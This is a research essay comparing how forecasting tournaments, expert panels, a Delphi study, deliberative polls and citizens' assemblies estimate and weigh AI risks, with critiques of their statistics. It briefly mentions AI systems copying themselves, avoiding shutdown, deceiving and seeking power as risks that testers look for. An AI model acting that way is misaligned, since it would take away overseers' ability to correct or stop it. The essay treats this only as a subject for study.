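Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how strong a useful one might be. A concerned person puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if the person is reasoning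 consistently.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. Even so, the two sides' most important questions mostly differed. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

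The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes also included a halving of the population or widespread misery. The groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

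This disagreement reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, and no test result will show which is the better comparison for AI. People who start from such different places can respond sensibly to the same arguments and still reach very different conclusions.

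The project therefore shows that long, well-informed argument did little to reconcile these 22 people. It provides almost no evidence about which side is right, since each side would have kept its view whether it was correct or merely stubborn. Nor does it show how an undecided official would respond, because the organisers chose participants who already disagreed strongly. Many of them probably had reputations or friendships tied to their views. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind by someone they trusted would signal surprising news, but deference could also explain it.

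In other fields, too, scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their theories, but they often come away with a better idea of when each theory applies. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report this in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which draws on 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. All 29 had finished their projects or nearly done so, so the findings probably overstate the benefits. Those scholars could also run an experiment on which their theories made different predictions, which people arguing about the year 2100 cannot do.

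The stalemate may matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. An official who hears only "0.12% against 20%" could easily assume that the sceptics wanted nothing done.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys many of the same people about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. It began in June 2025 and sends out a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second wave: 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public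 also answered.

The experts take the surveys seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Unlike the tournament, LEAP is not designed to have experts persuade each other, but it can track how the same people's beliefs change as AI develops.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the first. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 10 a change as large as the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months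 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, although no one had arranged a debate between them. Events may have brought the two groups closer, which four months of argument in the tournament did not do, but this question was much less contentious than extinction.

The same wave also covered AGI, defined as an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert's central date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' central date was 2047. A briefer who reports only "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves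 out the 20% chance that it won't come this century and the chance that it comes much sooner.

LEAP turned to catastrophe in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
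|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. To get an overall estimate, an official also needs the chance of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, the risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. With even chances it would be 6%. (LEAP also has a moderate scenario, which this example leaves out.)

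Getting those chances from the panel has proved difficult. An earlier wave asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute's report presented the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while giving it no chance. The institute revised its report after the criticism, but officials who had read the original may not know.

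*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, the panel had no way to say that it expected slower progress than that, and an official could mistake the 2% figure for the risk if AI progress stalls.

Participants in the ninth wave also estimated the chance that AI would cause a far smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public put it at 35%. Superforecasters therefore do give high probabilities to some alarming outcomes. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

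Policymakers have to weigh AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and the next wave asked about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The rapid scenario, which has five times the catastrophic risk, therefore also has the larger benefits.

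### Early signs that the panel underestimates AI progress

At least one of the panel's forecasts has already proved far too cautious. In late 2025, LEAP asked about the hard questions on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to answer 14% correctly in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot, but the forecast was still off by almost five years.

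Forecasts have been closer so far for METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast.

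Underestimating AI progress would also distort the panel's estimates of risk. The median expert thinks catastrophe is about five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. If progress is faster than the panel expected, the rapid scenario should get more weight. In the example above, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% increases the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 3.6% to 6%. That correction is worth making, but it is small compared with the gap between the sceptics and the concerned. It also assumes that the estimates within each scenario are right, and nobody has been able to score those for accuracy.

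### A Delphi with 272 experts

Another panel about as large as LEAP's group of experts gave much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study on 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, government and civil society.

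In September 2025, participants gave ratings and could explain them. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own. They did this again in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. To save time, the form already contained each person's previous answers. This is sensible with so many questions, but it made leaving an answer alone the easiest choice, so participants may not have reconsidered the estimates they left unchanged.

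For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as before, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception, cyberattacks and designing weapons, was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The estimate fell to about 12% assuming governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new efforts, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with them.

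Any one of several outcomes would count as "catastrophic" here, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. They warn that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. A 21.5% chance of "catastrophe" therefore can't be read as the chance of a million deaths, much less of extinction.

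The paper also says that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts surveyed specialise in AI risk and have no known forecasting record. Volunteers for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. The narrow confidence interval doesn't account for any of these problems.

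The answer format could also have raised the figures. Someone unsure how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. The experts did not simply split their points evenly, since their average for this risk leaned towards the severe end. But someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand has to put a tenth of a point in the last box, and many people would round up. This may help explain why no risk fell below 5%. The Delphi also reports means, which a few high answers can pull up, whereas the tournament and LEAP report medians.

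Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the 18 risks, because they are probably correlated. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks also overlap. For example, AI helping someone to make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. If every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the total would be no more than 21.5%.

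The table shows how much the question varied between projects:

| Panel | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |
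| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Experts 21.5% |

The panels were asked different questions, which explains many of these differences, but not all. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster would come by 2031 if it came by 2050. Combined with their 62%, this implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for an earlier date, even though their figure covered only one of 24 risks and used a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi's broader list of harms, such as mass surveillance, could explain some of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, so at least one panel's estimate is probably far off.

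The Delphi can still be useful for ranking risks, which was its purpose, because a ranking can hold even if everyone's numbers are too high by a similar factor. The ranking is limited, though, because the top three risks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for the difficulty of understanding AI systems' decisions. An official could use the results to see which risks specialists take most seriously, without treating 21.5% as a forecast.

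### Cyber risk and panels of language models

Narrower questions are easier to connect to evidence. In a malware workshop that used the IDEA protocol, Murray and colleagues gave experts results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and asked how a model with a given level of skill would change the chance of a successful attack. A test score alone doesn't measure harm, but the experts' answers make it usable as one part of a calculation of harm. The other parts might be the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage from each success.

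The estimate is still uncertain after the question is split into steps. If each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. But splitting the question lets people see which step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. For example, insurers and police forces have records of attacks and losses, even though nobody has records of AI catastrophes. The workshop got complete answers from only seven people, so it tested the method but did not produce a number that a government could rely on.

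Because experts' time is scarce, researchers have also tried using language models in place of human panelists. In tests against known benchmark results, frontier models' best estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true figures, but their stated ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration, since a panel that doubled every true figure would have a correlation of 1.

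Language models forecast ordinary events fairly well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, behind superforecasters at 0.081 but ahead of the median member of the public. In a spring 2026 Metaculus forecasting tournament, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 most active entrants. Models have improved since, so these results probably understate what a panel of models could do now.

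A panel of models is cheap enough to rerun whenever a new test result appears, which no human panel could manage. But ten copies of one model were trained on the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging all ten would reduce the typical error by only about 5%. Mixing models from different companies should help somewhat, and a ministry could widen the models' ranges according to how often the true values had fallen outside earlier ones. Neither step would help much in estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no earlier ranges to check.

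## Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls are designed to find out what the public would think about a policy if people had the time and information to consider it properly, whereas expert panels are usually designed to estimate what will happen. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) counts more than 150 such polls in 50 countries.

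### How a deliberative poll works

A typical poll takes a weekend, in person or by video. Each step is meant to counter a particular error:

| What organisers do | Error it is meant to counter |
|---|---|
| Draw a random sample and invite people, often for pay | Only people with strong opinions turn up |
| Survey them before they prepare | Nobody knows what people thought beforehand |
| Send balanced materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked | People lack facts or have heard only one side |
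| Assign people at random to small groups with a moderator | Like-minded people reinforce one another, or a few do all the talking |
| Let the groups question a panel of experts who disagree | The materials left something out, or one expert's opinion passes for fact |
| Repeat the survey in private, without asking groups to agree | People go along with the group |
| Survey a control group at the same times | Events in the news change everyone's opinion, and the poll gets the credit |

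The moderator can be a computer program. Stanford University's online platform puts about ten people in a video call, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and takes the group through the arguments for and against each proposal.

### Separating discussion from reading

Mailing a leaflet is much cheaper than bringing hundreds of people together, so it matters whether the event adds anything to the leaflet. In March 2002, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this with 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). Participants considered two local issues: passenger flights at the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received materials on both.

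Half of the groups discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. All participants answered the survey again before switching topics. By then everyone had been able to read about both issues but had formally discussed only one, so a difference between the halves should show the effect of the discussion and the expert panel.

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that the sessions produced most of the change in opinion on tax sharing. Participants moved towards voluntary sharing and away from compulsory sharing and full local control. The sessions had less effect on opinions about the airport, probably because people had already heard a lot about it. Two issues are too few to establish that deliberation changes opinions more on less prominent issues, but J-PAL notes that other deliberative polls have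 found the same pattern.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a larger experiment in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas. They surveyed 2,001 adults and showed 702 of them a half-hour video on the options for using it. Researchers, industry representatives, campaigners and politicians from all three major parties had approved the script. Sandefur and colleagues then invited 401 of the viewers, chosen at random, to a two-day event with small groups and expert panels, and 370 came. The table shows the effects some weeks later, in standard deviations, compared with people in areas where nobody saw the video:

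| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a quiz about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for paying revenue to citizens in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for public oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.33 would move someone from the median quiz score to about the 63rd percentile. The video alone taught people something but had no significant effect on their opinions. The event clearly changed opinions on exports, cash payments and social spending.

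Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself caused these changes. But the people they invited also spent two days hearing experts answer questions, and they learned more about the gas than people who only watched the video. Some of the change could have come from better information. In both experiments, the event had a larger effect than the materials alone, but neither experiment shows how much of the difference came from citizens talking to one another.

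### Movement towards extremes and lasting effects

Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they talk, and deliberative polls are designed to avoid this by mixing people. In Tanzania, participants were randomly assigned to groups of about fifteen, so some groups started with more one-sided opinions than others. If discussion strengthened majority opinion, people in the more one-sided groups should have moved further in the majority's direction.

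Sandefur and colleagues found no sign of this, but their estimates were imprecise. On cash payments, a one-point difference in the group's average starting opinion was associated with a 0.14-point difference in a member's final opinion (standard error 0.22), which is compatible with a true effect of 0.5. They estimated the influence of moderators much more precisely and found almost none (0.02, standard error 0.03).

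American results also suggest that deliberation does not polarise people. For *America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, 962 people deliberated online in 2021, and their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and colleagues, reports that majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to cut greenhouse gases, while Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. The parties' views moved closer together, but they could have done so without becoming more accurate.

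There is less evidence on how long the effects last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that people who had deliberated on five national issues voted differently from a control group about a year later. It attributes the difference to greater political engagement, which could persist after people had forgotten most of the facts they learned.

Fishkin co-authored all these studies. The two experiments used random assignment, but replications by people with no stake in the method would still be valuable.

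### Objections and Fishkin's replies

People who give up a weekend to discuss policy may not be typical. In New Haven, the 133 participants were only 13% of the people the organisers first interviewed. Fishkin replies that organisers can check for differences because the first survey also includes answers from the people who stayed at home. The New Haven participants were somewhat more educated and more likely to live in the city itself, but similar in income, gender and race. Fishkin and colleagues add that a good random sample is likely to represent the public better than the voters in a low-turnout election do.

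These replies concern who the participants are and what they think at the start. People who did not take part might still have reacted differently to the same arguments, especially if volunteers are more willing to change their minds.

The choice of materials is harder to defend, because someone has to decide which arguments to include. Fishkin relies on advisers from opposing sides, and on participants being able to ask experts about anything missing. This should work best when the sides are well known, as they were on Tanzanian gas. On AI catastrophe, the advisers would have to decide how much space to give someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20%. Giving them equal space might suggest to participants that the truth lies halfway between the two.

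Critics also question what makes an opinion better after deliberation. In Tanzania, participants moved towards the mainstream economic view on exports but still wanted to spend the revenue instead of saving it. An economist might say that they had failed to learn, or that they had good reasons to want schools and clinics now. Fishkin avoids judging the answers and defends the process, arguing that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions.

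The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes participants' opinions, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the sample represents the whole public, that the media can publicise participants' reasons, and that automated moderators could eventually let far more people take part. Even if these replies show that the results are democratic, participants' factual beliefs could still be wrong.

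### Deliberative polls on AI

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems.

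The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, but not generative AI. The poll therefore has little bearing on catastrophic risk, since most arguments about such risk involve more general systems. The Colorado sample was also small, at 52 people. If half of them support a proposal, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national sample.

Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls called Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for one on AI chatbots, held in October 2023. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. YouGov recruited them from panels that people choose to join, so they were not a random sample of the public, although YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population.

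Participants considered 38 proposals. For example, they rated whether chatbots should remember past conversations, imitate humans, give offensive answers or take part in romantic relationships. Five factual questions, all answerable from the briefing materials, tested their knowledge before and after. The average share of correct answers rose in every country:

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
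| Brazil | 30% | 34% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% |
| United States | 41% | 50% |

After a weekend on the subject, the share of American participants who correctly answered a question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up) rose from 34% to 50%. Chang and colleagues found that scores on questions with a single right answer rose as "don't know" answers fell, which suggests that people were filling gaps more than correcting mistakes. Nobody asked participants how sure they were, so it is impossible to tell whether their confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

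Opinion changed most clearly on privacy. The share of Americans who thought chatbots should use past conversations without telling the user fell from 44% to 34%, and support fell in the other three countries too. The share of people who thought AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Such shifts need to be checked against control groups. On a ten-point scale, German participants' rating of chatbots that imitate humans without telling users fell by 0.69 points. The rating also fell by 0.50 in the German control group, which did not deliberate, so little of the change can be attributed to the forum. Of 144 comparisons between participants and controls (36 proposals in four countries), 30 were statistically significant, only four of them in the United States. Chance would produce about seven significant results, so 30 is well above that, but most of the shifts remain unexplained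 by deliberation.

Meta also had some influence over the forum, as it chose the four countries and helped to run the event. An advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts for the panels. If the committee had overlooked an argument, its experts might well have overlooked it too, so the panels were a weaker check on the materials.

In a Norwegian experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, participants considered whether government should use AI to help decide where refugees live, what support unemployed people receive and which prisoners get parole. According to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre that includes Fishkin's lab, the experiment had a control group, and participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The researchers interpret this as experimental evidence that knowledge increases support for AI. But a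 deliberative poll provides discussion and contact with experts along with knowledge, so any of these could have caused the change.

Later polls have covered newer products. Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables* describes a Meta forum in which 550 Americans and Indians discussed privacy and wearable devices. In November 2025, another forum brought together 503 people from the same two countries to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Its industry partners included Meta, Microsoft and the AI company Cohere. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

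None of the proposals in Meta's 2023 forum called for a probability estimate or concerned catastrophic risk. The other polls also covered everyday uses of AI. The closest thing to a forecast was a statement that chatbots will lead students to lose their ability to think critically. Agreement fell from 60% to 53% in Brazil and barely changed in the United States. Nobody can determine whether the Brazilians' new answers were more accurate, because the poll set no date or test of critical thinking and collected no probabilities.

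### DeliberationBench and the assumption behind it

Chatbots can change people's political opinions, which may be harmful if they mislead users and helpful if they explain a policy properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging this influence by comparing it with how people's opinions change in deliberative polls. It is some reassurance if a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a poll did, but researchers should find out why if it moves them in the opposite direction.

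Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and randomly assigned 4,088 people to discuss one set of proposals, or travel, with one of six AI models. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after a conversation as they had in the polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot did not explain it. The six models had similar effects. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but it was practically unchanged after the conversations.

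Treating the polls as a standard assumes that their shifts come mainly from good influences, such as new information and reflection. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and call it reasonable, but it is doubtful for some of the data. More than half of the proposals (34 of 65) come from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, in which only four shifts differed significantly from the control group's. Most of the other shifts could be due to chance or the news. Random noise would tend to hide a relationship between chatbots and polls, so the overall finding is probably real. But it would be unwise to criticise a chatbot for moving people the "wrong" way on any one of these proposals.

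Kroner Dale and colleagues also have to assume that a different random sample would not have shifted in a dramatically different way. In Meta's forum, support for making chatbots humanlike rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany, although both countries had the same agenda. National differences might explain the contrast. A better test would be to run two polls in one country, with separate samples and materials written by separate teams.

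Agreement between chatbots and polls could also come from a shared mistake. If the briefing materials and a chatbot's training data both leave out an important argument, the poll and the chatbot will probably push people in the same wrong direction.

Beliefs about facts are better judged by whether they are true than by whether they match the result of a deliberative poll. Suppose people give each of many claims a 20% chance, and 30% of the claims turn out to be true. Their average Brier score is 0.22 (lower is better). If a deliberative poll moved them to 10%, their score would worsen to 0.25, while a chatbot that moved them to 30% would improve it to 0.21. Using the poll's result as the standard would make the chatbot look harmful, because it moved people further from 10%.

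Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may sometimes influence people for the better when a poll would not, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Their method is most useful for policy questions that have no correct answer, the kind deliberative polls were also designed for.

### What the results can tell a policymaker

Sandefur and colleagues also tested how a poll's results affect people who did not take part. They surveyed 124 Tanzanians from government, universities, development banks and charities, and showed a random subset what the citizens had concluded. This significantly changed answers to three of eight policy questions. On two of them, the professionals moved towards the public's position, becoming less keen to save the gas revenue and more keen to spend it on public services. On the third, about borrowing from abroad, they moved further away. The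 sample was small and self-selected, but the results suggest that professionals don't simply adopt the public's opinion.

A minister can learn from a well-run poll what people would want after thinking about a trade-off. For example, the organisers could ask participants whether they would accept a year's delay to a useful AI system if that cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Experts have no special authority on that question. But the poll can't show that the chance is 2%, because participants would have taken that figure from the briefing materials.

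Support for strict AI rules may rise after deliberation because participants learned about the danger from experts. A minister could easily treat that rise as further confirmation of the same experts' warnings, and so count one piece of evidence twice.

Organisers could still use deliberative polls to study calibration. Before and after the event, they could ask participants and controls for probabilities on twenty statements about AI, some factual and some forecasting the coming year. With several hundred people, this would show whether deliberation makes the public's confidence match its accuracy more closely. Asking about the chance of an AI catastrophe would be less informative because the answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked, as the survey of college graduates showed.

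## Citizens' assemblies and juries on technology

A deliberative poll ends with a private questionnaire, so participants do not have to agree. Members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together and vote on them. A minister usually receives the agreed text, not a record of each member's beliefs, and the organisers have shaped much of that text before the members meet.

### How an assembly works

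DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for governments and other sponsors, divides the work into stages before, during and after the assembly. Beforehand, the sponsor writes the remit, the question the members have to answer. The organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, weighted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. They also choose the witnesses, often with advice from an oversight committee.

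The members hear from the witnesses and question them. They then discuss the subject in small groups with facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on each one. The sponsor receives the report and may have promised to reply publicly.

Denmark pioneered citizen panels on technology. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held a consensus conference on genetic engineering. American doctors already used consensus conferences to agree on treatments, but the Danish panel was made up of ordinary people. The panel prepared over two weekends, wrote its own questions, helped choose the experts, questioned them in public and wrote a joint report. Many later assemblies give their members less control over the questions and the choice of experts.

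### The remit and the witness list

In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, praises this assembly for turning a distant target into concrete proposals. But the government's question already included the target, so the proposals are not evidence that citizens would have chosen 40%.

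A remit on AI can take just as much for granted. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations. Members could still object to particular uses, but a question that starts with "how" mostly leads people to set conditions. Asking "Should the county use AI to assess benefit claims?" would have made refusal an obvious option.

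Sponsors normally choose an assembly's topic. Ramis-Moyano, Lancha-Hernández and Pasadas-del-Amo (2025), in *Which mini-publics do they favour?*, review research on this and cite a warning that assemblies can become "market-tests", in which politicians gauge public reaction to a plan they have already made.

The choice of witnesses can bias the outcome even when nobody intends it to. If specialists are evenly divided on whether a risk is serious and the organisers pick three at random, there is a 25% chance that all three will be on the same side. With six witnesses the chance falls to about 3%, but each has less time to speak.

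### The Swiss assembly on AI

The most fully documented assembly on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association, designed and ran the sessions. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the whole process.

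The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. About 10% (734 people) answered a survey on AI, and 177 of them were willing to attend all four days. The organisers chose 40 members by a weighted draw, replacing people who declined.

| Group | University education | Far right of the political scale (8–10 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 734 survey respondents | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| 177 volunteers | 49.2% | 6.8% |
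| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The draw partly corrected for who had volunteered by balancing the group on education and politics. The organisers also knew people's views on AI but did not balance the group on those, which could matter a lot. If half the public liked AI, and these people were twice as likely as the rest to answer the letter and then twice as likely again to volunteer, they would make up four-fifths of the volunteers. Matching the members to the population on age and sex would do little to correct that imbalance.

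On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. He also covered open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. On the second day, Salathé spoke again, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members discussed what they had heard and voted on which issues mattered most, narrowing them to eight clusters. On the third day, they reduced these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, settled disagreements by vote and watched the organisers edit the final wording.

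The result was 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and others to society at large. These are typical:

| Issue | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Role of the state | A federal office for AI; lasting funds for AI research |
| Access and education | Public training in responsible use; more money for sport, theatre and other ways of meeting people |
| Work | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; support for changing careers |
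| Origin of content | A label for work made by humans; stronger copyright |
| Responsible use | Legislation and an independent audit body; a task force on cybercrime |

The proposal on research funds names EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples of what to support. EPFL organised the assembly, supplied its main witness and stood to gain from this proposal. The proposal may have arisen without anyone pushing for it, since a survey taken before any presentation found that 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Even so, a minister should not count it as independent support for EPFL's budget.

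Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They were well placed to judge whether the speakers treated them fairly, but would have had difficulty noticing an argument that no speaker had mentioned.

In an exit questionnaire, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but the final report does not give its size. The report also mentions no knowledge test and no second survey of the people who did not attend, so the change could have come from the witnesses, the discussion, the news or members' enjoyment of the two weekends.

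### Belgium's panel of 60

Belgium's government held a similar panel in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that 1,170 people responded to 16,200 invitations. The organisers selected 60, deliberately including many people under 26, and paid each €320 for three weekends. Only three of the 60 dropped out.

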